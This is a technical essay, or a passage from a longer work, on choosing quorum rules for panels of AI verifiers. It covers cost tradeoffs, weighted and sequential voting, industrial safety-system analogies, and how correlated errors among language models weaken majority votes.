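Suppose a data leak would cost the software company $2 million and a needlessly delayed release would cost $5,000, so *L* is 400. If 10% of claims are false, the company should require all three verifiers to accept. If only 5% are false, the boundary rises to about 648, which is above *L*, and requiring two of three is cheaper. A designer who doesn't know the share of false claims to within a factor of two can't settle this case by calculation.

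Requiring two of two verifiers to agree is never the best rule when a third vote is free. If two of three verifiers would accept a claim, the two-of-two rule accepts it only when the verifier left out is the one that would reject it. If accepting such claims is worthwhile, requiring two of three is better, and if it isn't, requiring all three is better. The reason to use only two verifiers is to save the cost of the third.

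An overall accuracy score can hide this tradeoff. In *HALLMARK*, requiring agreement across databases raised F1 from 0.975 to 0.985 but raised the false-positive rate from zero to 3.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false positive does.

Many designers won't know *s* or *L*. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes two classical rules for combining sensor reports. The Chair-Varshney rule requires each sensor's error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs. The Neyman-Pearson rule caps one error rate and minimises the other, so it needs neither priors nor costs. For a panel, a cap of 1% on false acceptances would allow two of three. A cap of 0.1% would rule out two of three and, narrowly, three of five. That leaves three of three, which rejects 27.1% of true claims, and four of five, which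 rejects only 8.1%.

### Reviewing claims that the panel did not accept

The threshold of 307 assumes that a false rejection is final. If a person reviews every claim the panel did not accept, and we assume for now that this reviewer is always right, wrongly rejecting a true claim only adds a review. Out of 10,000 claims, 10% of them false, requiring two of three verifiers to agree sends about 1,245 to the reviewer, and requiring all three sends about 3,439. The extra 2,194 reviews prevent about seven false acceptances, or one for every 308 reviews.

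Requiring all three verifiers to agree is then worthwhile if a false acceptance costs more than 308 reviews. If an engineer can review a claim for $100, the break-even cost of a false acceptance is about $31,000. It was about $1.5 million without review, when each false rejection cost $5,000. Cheap review therefore makes requiring all three to agree much more attractive.

A reviewer who makes mistakes can undo the panel's protection, because each false claim the panel rejects gets a second chance to be accepted. Of the 1,000 false claims in this example, the two-of-three rule accepts about seven, and the other 993 go to the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of those, that adds about 50 more. The combined false acceptance rate is 5.7%, which is worse than a single verifier's.

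It is safer to accept the claims that all three verifiers accept, send the reviewer only those that two accept, and reject the rest. The reviewer then sees 2,194 claims, of which about seven are false. Even if the reviewer had a 5% error rate, independent of the panel's, fewer than one false claim would get through, compared with seven under plain two of three. True claims would be rejected slightly more often than under two of three, depending on how many the reviewer turned down. However, a reviewer who finds only one false claim in every 300 may stop looking carefully, so a 5% error rate could be hard to maintain.

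*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) applies a similar three-way rule to verifiers that give scores. A verifier rejects answers that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and refers those in between to an "oracle", a source that supplies the correct verdict. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, because verifiers use their scales differently, and the method adjusts the pair after each verdict from the oracle. It also sends the oracle some answers that score outside the middle range. A panel needs similar spot checks, since a reviewer who sees only split votes will never find a unanimous mistake.

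### When verifiers differ in skill

An equal vote is best when the verifiers are equally good. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) describes equal voting among unequal members as a choice made for simplicity. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the best rule for unequal members, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. The rule assumes that voters are independent, that true and false claims are equally common, and that each voter has a single probability *p* of being right. It gives each vote the weight log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, and the side with more total weight wins.

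When three verifiers are each right more often than wrong, weighting their votes by log odds always reduces to one of two rules. If the best verifier outweighs the other two together, it decides alone. Otherwise any two outweigh the third, which is an ordinary majority vote. A designer can check which rule applies by comparing the best verifier's odds of being right with the product of the other two verifiers' odds, because adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds.

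Suppose one verifier is right 95% of the time (odds of 19) and the other two are each right 80% of the time (odds of 4). The product of the weaker verifiers' odds, 4 × 4 = 16, is less than 19, so the best verifier should decide alone. It errs on 5% of claims, while the majority would err on 5.6%. If one of the weaker verifiers improves to 90%, the product becomes 9 × 4 = 36 and the majority is more accurate, with an error rate of 3.3%. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give the corresponding condition for adding two members to a group: the newcomers' combined weight should exceed that of any existing member.

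Weighting votes can help more in larger panels. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) has an example with five voters in which a simple majority does worse than the best member alone, but a weighted majority does better. Two of the voters have weights of one third each, and the other three have one ninth each. If the first two are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and the weighted majority 92.7%.

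A single value of *p* isn't enough when false acceptances and false rejections have different costs. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives weights from each member's two error rates separately. This can justify giving one verifier a veto. Suppose verifier A accepts only 1% of false claims, B and C accept 10% each, and all three reject 10% of true claims:

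| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Any two of three | 0.0118 | 0.028 |
| A and at least one other | 0.0019 | 0.109 |

The two-of-three vote lets through more false claims than A alone, because B and C can outvote A. Requiring A's acceptance reduces false acceptances to about a sixth of the two-of-three rate but causes nearly four times as many false rejections. With 10% of submissions false, this veto is worthwhile if a false acceptance is more than about 74 times as harmful as a false rejection.

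These calculations treat the error rates as known, but a designer has to estimate them from a test, and log-odds weights based on a small test can be badly wrong. A verifier that answers all 20 test claims correctly gets an infinite weight and always overrules the others, although a verifier with a 10% error rate would get that score 12% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich prove that estimated weights come close to the true ones once there is enough data. For three verifiers that err 5% of the time, their bound requires testing each one on about 3,400 claims to be 95% sure that every estimated weight is within 1 of its true value, a factor of 2.7 in the odds. The bound is conservative, so a smaller test may often be enough.

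For small samples they analyse a less extreme weight, the observed share of right answers minus one half. No verifier can then outweigh two others that each scored above 75%, so a panel of three reasonably good verifiers in effect votes equally. The drawback is that the rule can't take advantage of one exceptionally good member. *TRUST* (2025), a design for auditing a model's reasoning, gives each type of auditor a weight. It sends each segment of the reasoning to people, language models or programs, sets a quorum for each type, and adds up the segments that pass, weighted by type. I expect most companies with three similar models and a few hundred test claims would do best with an equal vote, and should consider a veto only if one verifier is clearly better at catching false claims.

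 "

Optimal" weights are optimal only for the error rates that went into them, and those rates can change whenever a developer updates its model.

### Accumulating evidence instead of counting votes

Instead of fixing the number of votes in advance, as a quorum does, a reviewer can keep checking until the evidence reaches a set level. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* develops this approach for a person who questions a language model about one claim, a detail at a time. The reviewer first chooses δ, the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. The evidence starts at 1. For each check, the reviewer needs an upper limit *q* on the probability that a false claim would pass, allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/*q*, and the reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check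 fails or time runs out.

The rule works because evidence for a false claim cannot grow on average. Each check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q* with probability at most *q*, and otherwise reduces it to zero. Since the evidence starts at 1 and does not grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The reviewer can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient without weakening the guarantee.

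With δ = 0.05 the evidence has to reach 20, so checks that each catch a false claim half the time require five passes in a row (2⁵ = 32). In the paper's example, a reviewer tests a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by a random vector. Five such tests accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly gives rates of 6.2% and 93.8%, because the reviewer is more likely to slip in one long calculation. Four tests would miss the 5% target for false acceptances, and six would push true acceptances below the 90% target. The figures for human slips are assumptions, and halving the assumed mental load of the direct calculation would let it meet both targets too.

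Weak checks make the method impractical. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random each time, correctly 90% of the time. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 0.9% chance of finding it, so the reviewer needs 332 checks for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If only a fifth of the checks are random, and the rest follow the conversation and miss the failure, the reviewer needs 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would find the failure if the reviewer made no mistakes.

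For AI verifiers with *a* = 0.05, each acceptance multiplies the evidence by 20. To match the 0.725% false acceptance rate of two of three, the evidence has to reach 138, which takes two acceptances. Since any rejection is final, this is the same as the two-of-two rule, with its 19% false rejections. A version in which rejections aren't final would multiply the evidence by 18 for an acceptance and divide it by 9.5 for a rejection. For a false claim the average factor is 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 ÷ 9.5 = 1, so the guarantee still holds. Two acceptances and one rejection would leave the evidence at 34, short of 138, so the company would call a fourth verifier, whose acceptance would raise it to 614.

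When all three verifiers must agree, stopping at the first rejection also saves votes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that running checks in sequence this way does not change the acceptance probabilities. By its formulas, three of three needs an average of 2.54 votes per claim when 10% of submissions are false, and 1.22 when 90% are. Two of three, with the third verifier called only if the first two disagree, needs 2.17 and 2.10 votes in the same two cases. When most claims are false, unanimity is therefore safer and takes fewer votes.

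The guarantee requires the limit *q* to hold whatever happened in earlier checks, but the checks need not be independent. Random draws from a fixed list meet this requirement by design. An AI verifier's average error rate may not, since a claim that one model has just got wrong is probably a hard one.

In the paper's simulations, which used free-form questioning without guaranteed checks, the value of an acceptance varied widely between question sets. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned a larger Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9% of the right initial answers without a change and 14.9% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 4.5. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0% of the right answers and 32.1% of the wrong ones. That gap could be due to chance,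 but acceptance there was no evidence that an answer was right.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

Chemical plants and refineries have long faced the same choice in their automatic safety systems, where sensors vote on whether to shut down, or "trip", the plant. A missed hazard corresponds to a false acceptance, since the plant keeps running when it should stop, and a needless shutdown corresponds to a false rejection. Engineers write "2oo3" when two out of three sensors must vote to stop the plant, whereas a panel counts votes to proceed. If any *M* of *N* sensors can stop the plant, at least *N* − *M* + 1 must vote to continue for it to keep running. A panel that requires two acceptances out of two therefore corresponds to 1oo2, and one that requires two out of three corresponds to 2oo3.

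This conversion is easy to get wrong. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that the two-out-of-four (2oo4) formula in a technical report from ISA, an engineering society, is wrong because it does not account for the fact that avoiding a needless shutdown takes three of the four sensors.

*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a paper by the safety consultancy Kenexis, compares four arrangements. The last column here gives the paper's shutdown rates relative to a single sensor's.

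| Votes needed to shut down | Equivalent quorum for accepting | Probability of missing a hazard | Needless shutdowns, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | Single verifier | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1oo2 | Two of two | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2oo2 | One of two | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| 2oo3 | Two of three | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

Moving from 1oo2 to 2oo3 triples the probability of missing a hazard, much as it nearly triples a panel's false acceptances. According to the refining-industry magazine PTQ (2024), 2oo3 is better than a single device at both catching hazards and avoiding needless shutdowns, but no better than 1oo2 at the first or 2oo2 at the second. Kenexis attributes 2oo3's popularity to plants that need a high level of safety but can't tolerate the needless shutdowns of 1oo2.

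The figures in the last column look much better than a panel of verifiers can achieve. Two sensors cause a needless shutdown only if both are faulty at once, and technicians usually repair the first before the second fails. Kenexis's figures fit Ye's formula for independent faults if a repair takes about 72 hours. Verifiers all vote on the same claim, with no time to repair one before another fails, so going from one verifier to two of three reduces false rejections only from 10% to 2.8%.

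A stuck sensor changes the voting arrangement without anyone deciding to. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes how a two-out-of-three (2oo3) system becomes 1oo2 if one switch fails open and 2oo2 if one fails closed. Similarly, a verifier that rejects everything turns a two-of-three panel into two of two, and one that accepts everything turns it into one of two, though the panel would still produce verdicts as usual in both cases.

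The international standard IEC 61511 requires plant designers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns for every safety function, alongside its safety target. Ye gives safety reasons for this as well as financial ones. Operators who see too many false alarms lose trust in the system and may bypass it, and every restart is another opportunity for human error. A company whose panel blocks 27% of its sound releases should expect its engineers to look for ways around the panel. The weight given to a false rejection in the calculation of *L* should include that risk, which favours a lower quorum than delay alone would.

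Ye's formulas also include a term for faults that affect all the sensors together. He notes that when at least two votes are needed to stop the plant, independent faults coincide so rarely that engineers can usually ignore them and count only the shared ones.

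## Calculating the effect of shared errors

The error formulas for a panel need a term for shared faults, just as Ye's formulas for sensors do. A *shared error* occurs when two or more verifiers cast the same wrong vote on a claim. Independent verifiers make a few shared errors by chance, which the calculations so far include. Verifiers that learned from similar data or read the same faulty document make more shared errors.

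### A formula without independence

Suppose three verifiers check a false claim. They are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same error rate and every pair errs together equally often. Let *P*₂ be the probability that both verifiers in a given pair accept the claim, whatever the third does, and *P*₃ the probability that all three accept it.

With a quorum of two, the panel errs if any pair accepts. Adding up the three pairs gives 3*P*₂, but this counts a unanimous error three times, once for each pair. Taking away two of those counts leaves

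Two-of-three false acceptance = 3*P*₂ − 2*P*₃

For independent verifiers, *P*₂ is *p*² and *P*₃ is *p*³, which gives the earlier formula. The rate is *P*₃ for three of three and *P*₂ for two of two. If the verifiers aren't interchangeable, the sum of the three pairs' probabilities replaces 3*P*₂.

The formula also works on counts. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 false claims, each pair of verifiers wrongly accepts 21 claims in common, and all three accept 20 in common. A two-of-three panel would then accept 3 × 21 − 2 × 20 = 23 of the false claims.

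### A common cause

A *common cause* is a single fault that makes several verifiers err together. In the software company's case, it could be an outdated access list in the evidence package. Suppose that 2% of false claims come with such a list and that it always leads all three models to accept. On the remaining 98%, the models err independently. To keep each model's overall error rate at 5%, the independent rate has to be 0.03 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0306. Then

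*P*₂ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209

*P*₃ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ = 0.0200

and two of three fails at 3*P*₂ − 2*P*₃ = 0.0227. The table compares this with independent verifiers that have the same individual error rate.

| Quorum | False acceptance, independent errors | False acceptance, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Single verifier | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two of two | 0.0025 | 0.0209 |
| Two of three | 0.00725 | 0.0227 |
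| Three of three | 0.000125 | 0.0200 |
| Three of five | 0.00116 | 0.0203 |
| Four of five | 0.00003 | 0.0200 |

The two-of-three panel is still better than a single verifier, but it lets through about three times as many false claims as the independence formula predicts. If all three models must agree, the panel lets through 160 times as many as predicted. Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, because each one still errs 5% of the time. The outdated list accounts for two fifths of each model's errors and almost nine tenths of the two-of-three panel's.

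No quorum in the right-hand column gets below 0.02. More verifiers of the same kind would read the same list and accept too, so requiring nine acceptances out of nine would still let through 2% of false claims. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, analyses the same model and proves more generally that any rule that outputs one of the members' answers is wrong whenever all the members are wrong. This applies to weighted votes as well as quorums, so the log-odds weights that help when verifiers differ in skill can't get below 0.02 either.

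The floor weakens the case for requiring three of three. Under independence, going from two of three to three of three prevented 98% of the remaining false acceptances. With the floor, it prevents only 12%, and if wrong rejections are still independent at 10% per verifier, it raises false rejections from 2.8% to 27.1%. With 10% of submissions false, three of three now has the lower expected loss only if a false acceptance is more than about 819 times as harmful as a false rejection, up from 307. The company whose ratio was 400 should therefore no longer prefer three of three. Measured in false rejections, its expected loss per submission is 0.93 with two of three and 1.05 with three of three, both higher than the 0.90 it would incur by rejecting every claim unchecked.

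Adding a third verifier to a two-of-two panel, however, is less risky when errors are shared. If errors are independent, the third verifier nearly triples false acceptances. With the common cause, false acceptances rise only from 2.09% to 2.27%, and false rejections still fall from 19% to 2.8%.

A cause that misleads verifiers only some of the time is easier to overcome. If the outdated list misleads each model with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and each model's overall error rate stays at 5%, two of three fails with probability 0.0214, almost as often as before. Three of three fails with probability 0.0103, about half as often. Each additional acceptance the company requires would lower the failure rate further but also block more true claims.

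Verifiers can also share errors on true claims, as when a misleading warning in the package makes all of them reject. The formula for two of three is the same, with wrong rejections in place of wrong acceptances. Suppose such a cause affects 4% of true claims and each verifier's overall false rejection rate stays at 10%. The two-of-three rule then rejects 5.1% of true claims, compared with 2.8% if errors were independent, while the three-of-three rule rejects 20.9% instead of 27.1%. The three-of-three rule rejects a claim if even one verifier does, so it rejects fewer true claims when the verifiers' wrong rejections fall on the same ones.

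### What pairwise correlation leaves open

Researchers usually describe shared errors with a single number, the *error correlation*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For two verifiers with the same error rate *p*, it is

ρ = (*P*₂ − *p*²) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

In the common-cause example, ρ is (0.0209 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0475 = 0.39. A designer who knows ρ and *p* can calculate *P*₂ but not *P*₃, and the two-of-three formula requires both.

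At *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.4, *P*₂ is 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215, so a two-of-three panel fails with probability 0.0645 − 2*P*₃. At one extreme, whenever two verifiers err, the third errs too. *P*₃ then equals *P*₂, the panel fails with probability 0.0215, and requiring all three to accept would make no difference. At the other extreme, the three never all err together. *P*₃ is then zero and the panel fails with probability 0.0645, which is worse than a single verifier's 0.05, but requiring all three to accept would prevent every false acceptance.

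Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2010), in *Exact bounds on the probability of at least k successes*, show how to find such limits for a panel of any size, using linear programming. For three verifiers with *p* = 0.05, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand:

| Error correlation | Two of three fails between | Three of three fails between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 and 0.0075 | 0 and 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.00725 and 0.0218 | 0 and 0.00725 |
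| 0.2 | 0.012 and 0.036 | 0 and 0.012 |
| 0.4 | 0.0215 and 0.0645 | 0 and 0.0215 |
| 0.6 | 0.031 and 0.069 | 0.012 and 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.0405 and 0.0595 | 0.031 and 0.0405 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even the first row gives a range, because three verifiers can be uncorrelated in pairs without being independent as a trio. The lower limit for two of three is always *P*₂. When the correlation exceeds 2*p*, here 0.1, this limit is above the independence figure of 0.00725, so the independence formula is too optimistic whatever the pattern of errors. Above a correlation of about 0.3, a panel with these pairwise figures could be worse than one verifier.

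A two-of-three panel needs at least two wrong votes to make a wrong decision. If three verifiers each err on 5% of 1,000 false claims, they cast 150 wrong votes, enough for at most 75 wrong decisions. The panel's worst possible error rate is therefore 0.075, or 1.5*p*, where *p* is the error rate of each verifier. The panel reaches this rate when errors always occur in pairs, which gives a correlation of about 0.47 between any two verifiers. This could happen if each pair of models shared a weakness that the third lacked, for example if A and B had learned from the same faulty manual, B and C misread the same file format, and A and C both trusted code comments. Real panels are unlikely to fit this pattern exactly, but a designer who knows only the error rates can't rule it out.

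*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, gives an example with three classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), each right on six items out of ten. In one arrangement, all three are right on four items and only one is right on each of the other six, so the majority is right 40% of the time. In another, all three are right on two items, exactly two are right on six, and none is right on the last two, so the majority is right 80% of the time. The association between every pair is the same in both arrangements (0.33 on Yule's *Q*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independence). A third arrangement with the same pairwise figures gives 60%, no better than one classifier.

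Chen proves that for three or more models, no statistic computed from pairs can determine how often all of them fail together. The proof uses three models that each err half the time and are uncorrelated in pairs. They might never all err together, in which case the two-of-three formula gives a majority error rate of 75%, or they might all err together a quarter of the time, in which case it gives 25%. A designer therefore has to count unanimous errors directly, which requires a large set of false test claims because such errors should be rare.

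### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information as the panel's correlated votes. It comes from the variance of the average vote. If *k* verifiers each err with probability *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ *k*. For *n* independent votes, it is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives

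Effective number of votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Three verifiers with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 1.78, or about 1.7, independent votes. Five are equivalent to about 2.0 and nine to about 2.2. The number stays below 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, however many verifiers the designer adds. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, reaches the same limit for large collections of classifiers, but by applying the central limit theorem where its conditions don't hold. Zhu calls this an abuse of the theorem and describes the conclusions as speculative.

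The formula helps show whether another verifier of the same kind is worth paying for. In this example, going from three verifiers to nine triples the cost and adds the equivalent of about half an independent vote.

The effective number of votes can't give the panel's error rate, because it uses only the pairwise correlation. At a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 1.7, but a two-of-three panel may fail anywhere from 2.1% to 6.3% of the time. At the top of that range, the panel errs more often than a single verifier, even though 1.7 votes sounds better than one. There is also no sensible way to apply a quorum of two to 1.7 votes. A designer who wants to report the effective number should report *P*₂ and *P*₃ beside it.

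### Claims that differ in difficulty

Verifiers can also make shared errors when no single fault misleads all of them, because some false claims are harder to catch than others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops a theory of this for cascades, which are chains of checks where every verifier must accept the claim. A three-of-three panel is a cascade of length three.

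In Han's model, each false claim has its own probability of fooling a verifier, and given that probability, the verifiers err independently. *P*₂ is therefore the average of the squared probability across false claims, and *P*₃ is the average of its cube. To get exact formulas, Han assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With an average probability of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.39 between two verifiers' errors, the model matches the common-cause example on everything that a pairwise comparison can measure.

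| Quorum | Independent errors | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0.00725 | 0.0227 | 0.0385 |
| Three of three | 0.000125 | 0.0200 | 0.0122 |
| Five of five | 0.0000003 | 0.0200 | 0.0060 |
| Ten of ten | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.0200 | 0.0022 |

When claims vary in difficulty, requiring two of three verifiers to accept a claim gives a much higher failure rate than in the common-cause model, but requiring all three gives a lower one. Adding verifiers to the chain keeps lowering the failure rate, but slowly. The first verifier accepts 5% of false claims. The second accepts 42% of the false claims that the first accepted, because those are mostly the deceptive ones. The third accepts 58% of those that remain, and the tenth accepts 86%. Han shows that the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of verifiers when verifiers' errors are independent, but in this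 model it falls only as a power of that number.

The growing acceptance rates also make later acceptances weaker evidence. If verifiers never reject true claims, a first acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 20. A second would do the same if the verifiers' errors were independent, but with shared errors it multiplies the odds by only about 2.4.

Han then adds a blind spot, a share of false claims that every verifier always accepts. This brings back the common-cause floor and limits how much evidence any number of acceptances can supply. With a blind spot of 2%, acceptances can never multiply the odds that a claim is true by more than 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. Two independent acceptances would have multiplied those odds by 400.

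Han's own example uses weaker verifiers, which accept 30% of wrong answers on average. The correlation between their errors is 0.3, and half of the submitted answers are wrong. Of the answers that three verifiers all accept, 2.6% would be wrong if the errors were independent, compared with 8.7% under the model. With ten verifiers, the figures are 0.0006% and 1.8%.

Longer chains can even make results less accurate when verifiers also reject some right answers. In Han's example, verifiers accept an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69.0% with one verifier to 77.6% with three and 78.7% with five, then falls to 62.3% with twenty. If the verifiers' errors were independent, it would be almost 100% by then. The share falls because, in this example, right answers that nearly every verifier accepts are rarer than wrong answers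 that nearly every verifier accepts, so a long chain ends up removing right answers faster than wrong ones.

The theory has been tested only on data that Han simulated from the statistical model itself. Those tests show that the method can recover a known correlation, but not whether real verifiers behave this way. The assumption that one probability per claim applies to every verifier is reasonable for repeated runs of one AI model or for closely related models. It is less reasonable for models from three developers, because one might misjudge a claim that another easily gets right. Han acknowledges that such panels need a richer statistical model.

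Majority voting reaches a floor under varying difficulty even without a blind spot. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula, which gives each verifier a hidden, normally distributed score and counts an error when the score falls below a cut-off. The scores are correlated because they all include a shared component, which stands for the difficulty of the claim. For equally accurate and equally correlated verifiers, the error rate of an unlimited number of them is

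Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores. For *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 1%. On the hardest 1% of claims, each verifier is more likely to be wrong than right, so consulting more of them only makes a wrong majority more certain. The ρ here isn't the error correlation. Hidden scores with a correlation of 0.5 produce errors with a correlation of only about 0.2, so putting the error correlation into this formula would make the floor look far too low.

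Turkmen and colleagues report that the Gaussian model captures the errors of real language models well. Chen disagrees, at least for large groups. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A Gaussian model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that pairwise correlations can't represent. Seventeen problems is a small sample. The 5.2% also isn't a false acceptance rate, because the models may have given different wrong answers. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the size of the group, from nothing for pairs to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67, so it is probably small for a panel of three. It is riskier to use a Gaussian model that fits three verifiers to predict the errors of thirty.

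### When unanimous votes are the risky ones

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, study a panel of nine voters that can enter a shared failure state, for example because all nine have read the same false document. Each voter errs 20% of the time in ordinary conditions and 80% of the time in the failure state, which occurs in 10% of cases. Within each state, the voters err independently and at the same rate for true and false claims.

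The shared failure raises the majority's error rate from 1.96% to 11.57%. Part of that increase occurs because the failure state also raises a single voter's error rate from 20% to 26%. Nine independent voters who each erred 26% of the time would produce a wrong majority in about 5.7% of cases. Correlation therefore roughly doubles the error rate, which is serious but much less than the total sixfold increase.

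If voters were independent, nine identical votes would almost certainly be right. In this model, unanimous votes are wrong 10% of the time, or 24% of the time if voters err 90% of the time in the failure state. The failure state is rare, but it produces a large share of all unanimous votes. In ordinary conditions, nine voters who are each right 80% of the time agree on the right answer in only 13% of cases, while in the more severe failure state they agree on the wrong answer in 39% of cases.

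The same thing can happen with three verifiers. Return to the company's outdated access list, with 10% of submissions false and each model independently rejecting 10% of true claims:

| Votes to accept | False share, independent errors | False share, list always misleads | False share, list misleads each model 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0.32% | 0.12% | 0.50% |
| All three | 0.002% | 0.30% | 0.16% |

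If the list always misleads every model, a claim that passes two to one is less likely to be false than one that passes unanimously, because the dissenting vote shows that the list didn't mislead the models on that claim. The opposite is true if the list misleads each model only 80% of the time, so a designer shouldn't trust split votes more than unanimous ones without data. In both cases, unanimity is far weaker evidence than the independence formula implies.

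Spot checks of unanimous votes therefore become more important. If the list always misleads, the panel accepts about 20 of every 1,000 false claims unanimously and fewer than three on a split vote.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare ways of choosing which cases to check when a checker that errs 2% of the time can review about a quarter of them. If voters err 80% of the time in the failure state, checking the closest votes lowers the error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking cases at random. If voters err 90% of the time, checking the closest votes results in a higher error rate (9.98%) than checking at random (9.41%). Ranking cases by how much a check is expected to help, which in this case means starting with the unanimous votes, lowers the error rate to 6.73%.

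All these gains require a checker that isn't misled by the same failure as the voters. If voters err 80% of the time in the failure state and the checker errs every time, checking every case produces an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without checks.

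## How often AI verifiers make the same mistakes

The outdated access list gave each pair of verifiers an error correlation of 0.39. Researchers have measured similar and some higher correlations between real language models on several kinds of task. The harm to a panel depends partly on whether models that err on the same item also give the same wrong answer.

### Nine models on one panel

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple gave the same items to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama 4 models. Each item in the main test, MNLI, pairs two short texts, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, if a man is standing on a stage with a guitar, the model has to decide whether that implies he is a musician. A hundred people had labelled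 each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

Each of the nine judges erred on between 28.2% and 35.6% of 1,000 items. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, they were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns who voted independently, their majority was right about 94% of the time.

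Three further tests gave similar results. SNLI uses the same question with different texts. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it picks the better of two replies to a request.

| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes out of nine | Majority right | Best judge right | Majority right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
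| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without a set of labelled items. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Picking one of the nine judges at random would have given an average error rate of 32.5% on MNLI, compared with 28.0% for the panel. Voting did help, but by much less than the independence formula predicts.

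All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items with any dissent. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between MNLI's two wrong answers.

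### Which judges erred together

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different companies, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The least correlated pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout (0.161).

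A panel of the best judge from each of the seven model families had 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges making errors on the same hard items. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' outputs didn't help either, leaving the panel with between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

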